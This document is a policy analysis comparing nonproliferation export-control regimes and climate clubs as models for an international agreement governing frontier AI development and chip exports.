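A hypothetical missile has 1,200 kg of engine and structure, 2,075 kg of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second. With a payload of 800 kg, it reaches about 1,570 metres per second and flies 250 km, which is below the threshold range. With 500 kg, it reaches about 1,760 metres per second and flies 314 km, so it belongs in Category I even if its maker has only tested it with the heavier load. MTCR members take account of this trade-off between payload and range when they classify a missile.

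A training-compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, has some of the same appeal, because officials can calculate the figure from technical records without waiting for an accident. But training compute measures what went into making a model, whereas range and payload measure what a finished missile can do. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, explains in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that the range and payload figures define which missiles the regime treats as able to carry a nuclear weapon. No similar reasoning connects 10²⁶ FLOP to a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and better algorithms keep changing what that much compute can achieve.

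AI has trade-offs too, but no equation describes them. A developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, giving it software tools or distilling a larger model into it. How much this helps varies by task, and developers find out largely by testing. Anyone who has the weights can make such improvements after the sale. A missile's owner can modify it too, but has to rebuild each missile separately, whereas an improved model can be copied at almost no cost.

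The two thresholds also apply to different activities. Category I covers how a government should respond to a request to export a missile, whereas most proposed compute thresholds would govern how a developer trains and tests a model domestically, long before any export is considered.

Even the missile threshold has become dated, because the regime's founders were thinking mainly of missiles and large drones can also meet the Category I figures. The United States tried to persuade the other members to loosen the controls on some of these drones, and in 2020 it adopted its own, more permissive reading of the "strong presumption" for them.

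### The control on intrusion software

Wassenaar's attempt to control hacking software is a closer precedent for controlling an AI model. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" and internet surveillance systems to the dual-use list, according to Wikipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Human rights groups had been campaigning against companies that sold such products to repressive governments.

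The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes the device follow outside instructions. They listed the systems used to create, deliver and operate this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Officials hoped this would cover the hacking companies without restricting ordinary research.

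Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often has to show how an attacker could exploit it, and may need to send that demonstration to a software company in another country. A company under attack may want to send malicious code to foreign specialists within hours. Requiring export licences for these exchanges would delay the people fixing the flaw but not the attackers. The US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the rule in 2015 but did not put it into effect because so many companies and researchers objected. American negotiators then asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text.

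In December 2017 the members narrowed the control by exempting technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and by restricting the software entry more closely to tools for commanding and controlling intrusions. So governments can control software by function, but they took four years to correct a definition that specialists had criticised soon after it appeared. The same delay in AI would span several generations of models.

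The difficulty would be greater with a general-purpose model. Wassenaar's members could separate a product for controlling hacked phones from a researcher's report about a flaw. An AI model's ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and it is in the same weights as the ability to translate a letter. An exemption based on purpose would therefore have to depend on who uses the model and how they get access, since nobody could apply it to the weights alone.

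### Consensus since the invasion of Ukraine

The regimes change their lists by consensus, which is slow even among friendly governments. The nuclear suppliers were inactive from 1978 to 1991, although their guidelines stayed in force. Their full review of their lists took from 2010 to 2013 and produced 54 amendments. Governments then have to put the changes into national law. In May 2019, for instance, the United States adopted some of the changes that Wassenaar's members had agreed on in December 2018, choosing recently developed technologies that it considered essential to its security (Federal Register, 2019).

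Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement in Wassenaar much harder, because Russia is a member and many other members have imposed sweeping export controls on it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) could report only that work on the lists had "progressed".

The members have still agreed on some changes. At their plenary in December 2025, they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The next plenary is due in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth year.

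The chair's statement does not mention the proposals that failed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the list, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting controls on items that Wassenaar had discussed. In September 2025 the European Commission added such items to the EU's own list. They include quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which cites the European Parliament's research service. The update took effect on 15 November, according to the law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. Britain keeps a national dual-use list alongside the one based on the regimes,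 as the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) shows.

Wassenaar's members reached agreement on parachutes, but some of the technology most relevant to AI went onto lists outside the regime. This keeps the controls up to date but loses part of the regime's purpose, because members must notify one another of refusals only for items on Wassenaar's own lists. Unless the states with matching controls set up their own exchange, a company that is refused a chipmaking tool in one state can try another, where officials may not know about the refusal. Each state can also word the entry differently and set its own technical limits.

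The war exposed an older weakness in Wassenaar. Its members report refusals only for exports to non-members. Russia is a member, so a government that refuses to sell it a sensitive item has no duty to notify the others, even though many of them now want to restrict Russia most. The founders designed the procedure for dangers outside the group. A club of all holders could easily have the same problem if its members wanted to restrict one another.

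Russia's membership has not stopped every regime from working. Argentina's ambassador Francisco Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, reported on behalf of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia and China, that the group had changed its lists after its plenaries in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Australia Group, which met in Sydney in July 2025, avoids the problem because Russia is not a member.

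The nuclear suppliers probably find agreement easier because most of their controls are meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, a goal Russia shares. Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment restrict Russia itself, so it has a strong reason to block them. China would have a similar reason in an AI club that tried to control the same goods. It might have less reason to block a rule against selling a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon.

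## Whether supplier regimes slowed the spread of weapons technology

Supplier regimes may be part of the reason few states have nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, but most states never tried to get either. Some that did try gave up because they ran out of money, changed governments or came under American pressure. Measuring what a regime achieved would require knowing how far these states would have got with willing suppliers. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence consists of case histories and a few statistical comparisons between countries.

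### Condor II

After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina decided to build a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. The missile, the Condor II, was meant to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. According to NTI, an American research organisation that studies weapons of mass destruction, Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion, while Egypt acted as a middleman. Over 150 West European engineers and 20 firms contributed expertise. According to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997), American intelligence concluded in 1988 that the aim was to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

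The project kept receiving supplies after the MTCR's launch in April 1987. According to Bowen, it became clear the following winter that firms in several member countries were helping Argentina. So were suppliers in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. By 1990 Argentina had built five prototypes.

An American criminal case probably did more damage. In 1988 prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy with conspiring to export missile materials, and he later admitted illegally exporting about 200 kg of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the affair, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Iraq stopped paying the same year, after its long war with Iran. One estimate put the cost to Argentina of continuing alone at $6.6 billion or more, when Argentine prices were rising by 40% a month. The United States also threatened to withhold credits,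 and later agreed to sell Argentina advanced computers and nuclear technology. Argentina ended the programme without ever flying the missile, and by 1993 had agreed to tear down the plant.

Bowen attributes the cancellation of Argentina's missile largely to the MTCR members' embargo and American diplomacy. NTI's account gives more weight to a lack of money. Argentina probably could not have paid for the missile even if every supplier had been willing to sell. The guidance system still did not work when the project ended, perhaps because of the embargo or perhaps because the engineering was difficult.

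Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, lists Condor II among the regime's successes, along with programmes that Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan gave up. He concedes that outside events helped in virtually all of these cases, but argues that the regime's agreed standard let diplomats take advantage of those events. The Condor II record supports this argument better than the stronger claim that the controls stopped the missiles.

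### India's cryogenic engine

The delay is easier to measure for India's cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted the engine so it could launch heavier communications satellites. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, ISRO expected development to take about 15 years if it worked alone, or six with imported technology. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two engine stages and the technology to make more, for about $128 million.

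The engine was far above the MTCR's limits. Neither country was a member, though Moscow had promised in 1990 to follow the guidelines. In May 1992 the U.S. government said that all MTCR members considered the deal inconsistent with the guidelines, and it imposed two-year sanctions on both agencies. The United States then offered Russia a $400 million space-station contract and access to the commercial launch market. In 1993 Russia canceled the technology transfer, but it still delivered seven finished stages.

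ISRO's chairman predicted an Indian version of the engine by 1997. The first engine caught fire 13.7 seconds into its first test in 2000, and the first flight failed in 2010. A flight succeeded on 5 January 2014, as Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) recounts.

ISRO's leaders blamed the denial of technology for the two decades India took to develop the cryogenic engine. The agency had forecast that development would take six years with Russian help and 15 without, a delay of nine years. The engine flew about 17 years after the six-year plan would have delivered it. But the forecasts were poor, and the six-year plan might well have slipped too. India took two decades even though it already had some Russian drawings and had bought the special materials from Russia by 1996. ISRO had also neglected its own cryogenic research in the 1970s and turned down a cheap French offer. A decade is a reasonable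 but uncertain guess at the delay the denial caused.

The delay affected satellites far more than weapons. American officials worried that knowing how to integrate rocket stages would help India build long-range missiles. But India already had solid-fuel missiles of this kind, and Ghoshal argues in *India's GSLV Mark III* that it would have made little sense to base an intercontinental missile on a cryogenic engine. Despite the delay, India later tested a missile with a range of at least 3,500 km.

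Russia sold India finished rocket stages but not the means of making them, much as a country might sell AI chips while withholding the lithography machines. India could launch satellites while it worked on its own engine, and its engineers learned from flying the Russian stages. Selling finished goods can therefore give away some of the knowledge the supplier is trying to protect.

### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

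Before 1991, Iraq bought unlisted dual-use goods for its nuclear programme from Western firms. The missile controls had a similar gap. The US Commerce Department could block an export over missile concerns only if the item was on the MTCR's list, and Bowen writes that the list could not possibly include everything useful for a missile. Washington adopted a catch-all control for missile, chemical and biological programmes in December 1990. The nuclear suppliers added their dual-use list only after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's programme.

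SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* says that diverted foreign supplies were prominent in the known cases of nuclear proliferation, and calls all of these cases export control failures. That is fair, but the known cases are a biased sample, because a programme that stalls after an official refuses a licence may never become known. Even Iraq, after spending billions of dollars, had no bomb by 1991. It had tried and failed to enrich uranium by several methods, including centrifuges, before it settled on electromagnetic separation.

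Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded the controls by taking centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor in the 1970s. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from there to Pakistan, and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's network bought and made parts through companies in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia, which was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after a shipment of centrifuge parts was seized on its way there.

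Export licensing could do little to prevent Khan's original theft, because he did not apply for a licence. It had a better chance of stopping shipments of parts, so the network relied on brokers to get around it. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) expected nuclear trade to pass increasingly through intermediaries in countries that were outside the group and had no system for controlling it. Someone who steals a model's weights has an easier task than Khan did, because they only need to buy or rent chips rather than build centrifuges.

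By 1993, according to Bowen, North Korea was the only country still prepared to sell complete missiles openly in violation of the MTCR's standards. It exported Scud missiles and the technology to produce them to Iran and Syria despite American sanctions. The sales were a major source of income, and the country was already under a comprehensive embargo, so the MTCR's members had little left to threaten it with.

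The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* argues that stricter enforcement among MTCR members would tend only to raise the profits of sellers outside the regime. If so, buyers would pay more, and Bowen thinks higher prices were one of the ways the regime slowed missile programmes. Higher prices would also give outside sellers a reason not to join.

### What the statistical studies show

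*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tests whether foreign help makes a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig classes help as "sensitive" if a supplier helps a state design or build a weapon, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. His statistical model estimates how much sensitive help multiplies the chance that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year, controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade.

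The model's coefficient for sensitive help is 2.093, so the multiplier is *e*^2.093, or about 8.1, an increase of 711%. The ranges in the table are calculated from Kroenig's standard errors.

| Factor | All states: multiplier (95% range) | States with weapons programmes: multiplier (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive nuclear help | 8.1 (2.3 to 28) | 4.4 (1.1 to 17) |
| Industrial capacity (makes steel, can generate over 5,000 MW) | 31 (14 to 66) | 26 (6 to 117) |

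The second column is more relevant to export controls because it leaves out the many states that never sought a bomb. It covers only 18 countries, and the effect of help could be slight or enormous or anywhere in between. The ranges are wide because only nine states got the bomb in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help.

Suppliers may choose to give nuclear help to states that would have succeeded anyway. Kroenig therefore also compares recipients with similar states that received none, and finds an even larger effect. But he could match states only on things he could measure, which don't include a government's determination. He also presents Egypt in his case histories as a state that failed for lack of substantial help, although his own data list it as receiving French reprocessing assistance in 1980.

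The study tests the effect of sensitive nuclear help rather than of supplier regimes. France helped Israel and the Soviet Union helped China as deliberate policy, and no licensing system would have stopped them. The study's definition of help also excludes ordinary dual-use exports, which take up much of a regime's work. Its list of recipients does give a clue about the regimes, though. From 1976 to 1980, three countries began receiving sensitive help from Italy, West Germany or France. The four later recipients (Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea) got theirs from China or Pakistan, both then outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Western suppliers seem to have stopped making new deals of this kind, and suppliers outside the group took over. The group can't be the only reason for this change, since it was inactive for most of the 1980s.

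In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) doubts that controlling technology can still work. He examined centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology was no longer a real constraint by the 1980s. Since a secret centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect, he wants policy to focus on why states want the bomb.

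Iraq's failure with centrifuges in the 1980s counts against the strongest version of this argument, because it shows that a particular team can fail to build a design that is simple enough for most countries. Fewer countries have also built bombs than have acquired centrifuges. Kemp would reply that most countries that acquired centrifuges but built no bomb did not want one. If that is right, an AI club would have a harder task than nuclear suppliers, who have had to hold back only a handful of determined buyers, whereas almost every government and large company wants advanced AI for ordinary reasons.

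American pressure complicates all these comparisons. A review published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF notes that the suppliers' group appeared in the mid-1970s alongside new US sanctions policies, so their effects are hard to separate. Trade can also give suppliers some leverage. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian programmes add to a state's technical capacity but also restrain it politically, partly because a parallel weapons programme is more likely to be detected.

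There is less statistical evidence on missiles. Knox (2017) compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles and concluded that the MTCR had slowed their spread. But a trend over time cannot separate the regime's effect from that of the end of the Cold War, which removed the Soviet Union as the main seller. The MTCR also covers cruise missiles, yet the number of states that had them rose from three in 1987 to 23 by 2021, according to *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021).

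### Which buyers the controls slowed

A common summary of this history is that supplier regimes delay the spread of technology, work best against buyers without their own industry, and are weakened by sales from non-members. The Indian engine is good evidence of delay. Condor II is weaker evidence, since the project ended for several reasons at once.

The second part, that refusing help does more harm to less industrial states, is only half right. Kroenig's figures show that industrial states are much more likely to get the bomb, but he does not test whether refusing help harms the others more. Libya fits the claim, since it had oil money and bought a weapon design and centrifuge technology from Khan's network but never got close to a bomb. North Korea does not fit well. It was poor and isolated, yet it tested a nuclear device in 2006 using plutonium from its own reactor. Spector says the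 MTCR's worst setbacks were the missile programmes of Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, which have little in common industrially. All five were outside the regime as their programmes grew, and all had enemies they took very seriously, so determination seems to matter at least as much as industry.

Non-members were the main source of weapons technology in the later cases, but members supplied much of the equipment for Iraq and the Condor II missile. Supply from members fell after their governments tightened export laws, which they could do quickly once they were embarrassed. Nobody found an equally quick way to stop Pakistan or North Korea from supplying others.

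### The 2008 exemption for India

The nuclear suppliers also deliberately weakened one of their own rules. The Iraqi scandal had led them in 1992 to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, as the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* recounts. India, which the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, could not meet this condition without giving up its weapons.

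In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade between their countries. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards. Congress changed American law in 2006, and the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008. The plan still needed approval from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where any one of 45 governments could block it.

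The group met in Vienna in August and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that wanted conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon. The United States lobbied them hard. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly repeated his country's voluntary moratorium on testing, and the next day the group approved the exemption. It does not end automatically if India tests, but members can call a meeting to decide what to do.

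Supporters could point out that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, that India had agreed to follow the group's export guidelines, and that it had no equivalent of the Khan network. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. They also objected to the precedent. Other states had given up the option of nuclear weapons partly in return for civilian trade, and India was getting that trade while keeping its weapons.

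The regime survived the exemption. In 2011 the members agreed on stricter conditions for transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, including NPT membership, a condition India does not meet. But the exemption made it harder to present the group's rules as technical standards that applied to everyone. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, though China continued to sell Pakistan reactors. The consensus rule usually makes change difficult, but members agreed to the exemption in about two weeks once the most powerful member wanted it for a country it was courting.

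## What makes states join a club: the climate-club model and its tests

Pakistan and North Korea could keep selling weapons technology partly because the supplier regimes gave them little reason to stop. Climate economists have put more effort into the problem of how to give outsiders a reason to cooperate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether or not the country that emits it belongs to an agreement, so a climate club achieves little if the big emitters stay out. The best-known proposal is to make staying out expensive.

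### Free-riding

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, works out how little countries would do about emissions if each could free-ride on the others' cuts. Let γ be the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does worldwide, say $25. A country that suffers a share θ of the damage has reason to price its own carbon at only

τ = θ × γ.

A country with a tenth of the world economy and a tenth of the damage would therefore choose a price of $2.50. The average price across all countries, weighted by size, is γ times the sum of their squared shares. That sum is about 12% for the world's economies, so countries acting alone would price carbon at roughly an eighth of the price that would be best for them all.

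Voluntary agreements improve on this less than one might hope. Two countries both gain if each sets its carbon price to count the other's damage as well as its own. But as more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what any of them would choose alone. Leaving becomes more tempting, because a country that leaves saves the cost of its cuts while the others continue most of theirs. In a simplified model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the carbon price would reach a fifth of the efficient level.

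### Nordhaus's club

The proposed club has two rules. Members must keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, using any mix of taxes and tradable permits. They must also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

A tariff based on each product's carbon content would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. Nordhaus wants the tariff mainly to make countries join, and a uniform rate does this better. The uniform tariff would conflict with existing trade law, so he proposes changing the law to allow it and to forbid retaliation.

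His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne, each with eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, a program started with one set of members and let random groups of regions join or leave whenever every region in the group gained by it. The program stopped when it could find no more such moves. It found a stable club in 38 cases and cycled among clubs of similar size in the other six.

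Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside.

The club struggles at high carbon prices because the cost of complying rises much faster than the penalty. Raising the price from $25 to $100 means cutting emissions by 72% instead of 18%. In the simplified version of the model, costs rise with the square of the cut, so a cut four times as large costs sixteen times as much, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. Small penalties can therefore support modest obligations, but not very demanding ones.

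Regions also differ in how readily they join. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Joining is more expensive for carbon-heavy economies, while countries that trade a lot have more to lose by staying out.

Nordhaus works through the American decision on whether to join, assuming that the other high-income countries have joined and that the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

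| Tariff on non-members | US gain if it joins | US gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

With no tariff, the United States does better outside the club. It spends $0.3 billion on cutting emissions instead of the $11.9 billion it would spend as a member, and still gets most of the benefit of everyone else's cuts. With the tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade. Joining also brings in $36.7 billion, because the United States can then impose the tariff on the countries still outside. So in this example, the profit from penalizing others is a stronger reason to join than avoiding the penalty. That profit disappears once everyone has joined, but any country that left would then face a tariff from all the others.

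Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for instance, raise energy prices in Europe. But a small tariff can benefit the importing country, because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. Members of a climate club therefore have a selfish reason to carry out their threat to put tariffs on outsiders, and outsiders have more reason to believe it.

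### The joining condition

More generally, a state that looks only to its own interest joins when

cost of compliance < loss from the penalty + benefits forgone by staying out.

The cost of compliance here is net of what the state gains from its own compliance. For the United States in the example above, this cost is $8.2 billion, compared with a penalty of $15.6 billion and forgone benefits of $36.7 billion.

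In this toy example with invented numbers, complying with the club's rules would cost a state $10 billion a year, and the only benefit of joining is avoiding the club's tariff. To keep the arithmetic simple, the state bears the whole tariff and its exports don't fall.

| Exports to the club | Tariff | Cost of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 3% | $12 billion | Joins |
| $400 billion | 2% | $8 billion | Stays out |
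| $200 billion | 3% | $6 billion | Stays out |

If the state exports $400 billion, it is indifferent between joining and staying out at a tariff of 2.5%. If members also shared something worth $3 billion a year to it, such as technology or cheap finance, it would join even at a tariff of 2%.

The last row shows why such a club is hard to start. A club with few members buys less from the state, so the same tariff does less damage. The founders need either a large combined market or a higher tariff, and a higher tariff is more likely to start a trade war. Nordhaus leaves open who would found the club and how. He also assumes that non-members don't retaliate, which is a strong assumption for a tariff on all of China's or India's exports.

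### The clubs that governments founded

The G7 countries agreed in 2022, at Germany's initiative, to set up the Climate Club, and launched it at the UN climate summit in December 2023. It helps governments cooperate on cutting emissions from heavy industry. Its name comes from Nordhaus's idea, but it lacks the penalty tariff he proposed to make countries join.

In *Collaborating and Delivering on Climate Action through a Climate Club*, a 2022 report commissioned by the German finance ministry, Stern and Lankes advised the G7 to build an open club. They recommended that it strictly observe trade law, admit countries with different climate policies, and involve developing countries in its design from the start. They conceded that such a body would not really be a club in the exclusive sense and suggested calling it an alliance. The G7's club has since grown to 46 members, according to *Climate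 club politics*, Unger's 2026 review of 136 publications on the subject. Germany had courted countries in the Global South to make the club more representative.

Most of the publications Unger reviewed discuss hypothetical clubs. Among the real ones, she found none of the kind Nordhaus proposed and none that uses a tariff. Existing clubs mostly share knowledge, train officials and draw attention to neglected topics. Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance have promised to give up coal power, but when they joined, most had no coal in their energy mix or had nearly finished phasing it out. About 160 countries have joined a pledge to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030. Four years into the pledge, only a few had concrete plans for doing so.

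This is roughly what we would expect from the joining condition. A club with no penalty attracts states that give up little by joining, either because they have already done what it asks or because nobody will make them do it. But this evidence doesn't test the more interesting half of Nordhaus's argument, that a tariff would bring in reluctant states, because no club has tried a tariff.

The United States and the EU came close to forming a climate club in their talks on steel and aluminium between 2021 and 2024. They discussed taxing all imports of steel made with carbon emissions above a set limit, and hoped to let other countries join later. According to Unger, the United States wanted to exclude China. She suggests that the EU may instead have hoped to push China into making cleaner steel. The same tariff could have served either aim, but a country has no reason to pay to meet the club's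 standard if the club will refuse it anyway.

In *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) explain why governments keep choosing the weaker kinds of club. They distinguish normative clubs, whose members declare a shared goal; bargaining clubs, which help the major powers negotiate; and transformational clubs, which use benefits and sanctions to change what their members want to do. Nordhaus's proposal is transformational, which they consider the least feasible type because large powers rarely accept binding rules with sanctions attached. They think high carbon tariffs would be more likely to provoke retaliation or legal challenges than to attract other big emitters. In their view, Nordhaus explains how such a club would work once it existed but not how to create it. Most of the 24 diplomats, officials and academics they interviewed had never heard of climate clubs.

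Small groups can still be useful for bargaining. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, gives the example of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. Two weeks of talks among all the parties had failed to produce a treaty before a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short political statement. With fewer countries, there were fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals, and private talks left less opportunity for posturing. The early trade rounds after 1945 benefited in the same way. But reducing the number of countries doesn't change what each one wants. The Major Economies Forum brought together 17 large economies before Copenhagen and never agreed on actual emissions cuts. Falkner concludes that small groups can help rivals talk and reward countries that are already willing, but are unlikely to remove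 the underlying obstacles to an ambitious agreement.

### The EU's carbon border levy

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the nearest thing to a climate penalty now in force. It charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertilizer. The charge has applied to goods imported since January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report these emissions. Its main purpose is to stop companies from moving production to countries with laxer climate rules.

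Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the levy applies to particular goods according to their carbon content, and a government cannot exempt its exporters by joining a club. Unger treats the levy as domestic EU policy rather than as a club. Nordhaus expected this kind of duty to have little effect on participation because it leaves most of an exporting country's economy untouched.

China and India have both objected to the levy as a unilateral trade barrier. Both have also been building their own carbon markets, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The levy gives them some reason to do this, because the EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, and a government may well prefer to collect that money itself. But China's national market opened in 2021, before the levy became law, so at most the levy strengthened an existing policy.

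Poorer exporters have a different complaint. Many lack the means to measure their emissions the way the EU requires, and had no say in the rules. Unger found that only about a tenth of the writing on climate clubs mentions fairness.

### Chips as the penalty

In most versions of an AI club, the penalty for staying out would be losing access to advanced chips, cloud services or frontier models. How much this hurts a state depends on which of these it can replace.

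Two states of the same size can respond differently to the same club, as another example with invented numbers shows. Each gets $20 billion a year from using advanced AI and would pay $10 billion a year to follow the club's rules. The first imports all its chips and models. Losing them would cost it the full $20 billion, so it joins. The second can replace four-fifths of the value with its own chips and models. It would lose only $4 billion, so it stays out. The club has gained a customer that was never likely to build a dangerous frontier model, while the rival laboratory it worried about most remains outside.

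China is much closer to the second state than to the first, although its own chips are scarcer and slower than American ones. It can also retaliate, for example by restricting minerals that chipmakers need. An allied club that already keeps its best chips from China has imposed much of this penalty before making any demand, so it would have to offer to relax some of the controls to give China a reason to accept safety rules.

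Unlike a small tariff, withholding chips costs the seller money, as most sanctions do. Each member gives up sales and would like another member to bear the loss. Nuclear suppliers use no-undercut rules to try to solve this problem. A refused buyer also has a reason to develop substitutes, so the penalty weakens over time, whereas a tariff keeps its force for as long as the outsider wants to sell to the members.

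Cloud services may be a better lever than chips in this respect. A provider can quickly cut off a customer and restore access if the customer's government changes its mind, whereas a supplier can't take back chips once the buyer has them. Withholding models is a weaker threat, because an outsider can usually download an open-weight model that is only some months behind.

A club could avoid depending on chips by putting a tariff on all of an outsider's exports, as Nordhaus proposed for climate. That would hurt a large exporter such as China far more than losing AI services would. But Nordhaus warns that such tariffs could endanger the trading system and says governments should not use them for every worthy cause. Governments that want exceptions to trade law for both carbon and AI would find it harder to argue that either is a special case.

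Whether states join a club depends as much on what it requires of them as on the penalty for staying out. Reporting accidents and letting outsiders test new AI models would be a relatively light burden, so moderate pressure might be enough. A halt to frontier training would be more like the $100 carbon price, which not every state in the climate-club model accepted even under the strongest tariff.

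### One defector and the value of the lead

Every country's emissions add to the same global total. If a country with a tenth of the world's emissions stays out of a climate club, the members lose about a tenth of the possible cuts, and they can make up some of the difference by cutting more themselves. AI accidents are different because extra care in one laboratory does nothing to prevent an accident in another.

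Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten laboratories each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 18%. If nine join a club whose precautions reduce their own risk to 0.2% each, the total falls to just under 4%, and the laboratory outside accounts for more than half of what remains. The club is therefore a large improvement even with one laboratory missing, but it could lose most of this benefit if the outsider takes advantage of the others' caution to hurry ahead. If the outsider's own risk rises to 15%, the total is back above 16%.

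Publishing dangerous model weights is a harder case, since one developer out of ten is enough to spread the capability to everyone.

States would also have different reasons to defect from an AI agreement than from a climate one. A country that ignores a climate agreement gets somewhat cheaper energy, but it doesn't gain much from being the world's largest emitter. The leader in AI may gain a military advantage and a dominant position in several industries. The cost of compliance therefore depends on what rivals do, rather than being fixed at $10 billion. A state falls behind if it slows down alone, and gains the most if it carries on while the others slow down. If leading were worth $100 billion a year to the state in the first toy example, the tariff on its $400 billion of exports would have to exceed 25%, far above any rate Nordhaus tested.

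Self-interest may also favor caution. On average, countries suffer less than 10% of the damage from climate change at home, which is why they do so little about it unprompted. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might harm their own country first, or harm everyone so badly that the size of each country's share would hardly matter. A government that believed this would have good reason to be careful even without a penalty, while one that thought the risk remote would see only the disadvantage of falling behind. Much therefore depends on whether governments agree about the danger, and a tariff cannot bring about that agreement.

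Nordhaus's model doesn't include a catastrophic climate threshold, beyond which every region would suffer unlimited damage. Nordhaus does discuss one, and says that an agreement to stay below it might survive one country leaving but not several countries coming and going.

His result for voluntary groups is more encouraging for AI than for climate. Groups of two or three countries can hold together without a tariff, but they are too small to reduce emissions much. Two or three states could cover most frontier AI development. Each would face a lower risk of an accident abroad, which it cannot achieve alone, as long as it could check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

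## Designs for a frontier AI club

Most published designs for an AI club start with the United States and its allies, and some start with countries that have almost no frontier laboratories. Few start with the two or three states that have most of these laboratories. The designs differ in who belongs, what members must do, what they get in return and how non-members are treated.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

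Belfield borrows the NPT's link between nuclear exports and IAEA safeguards. Parties to his Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The agency would write standards for frontier training, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy.

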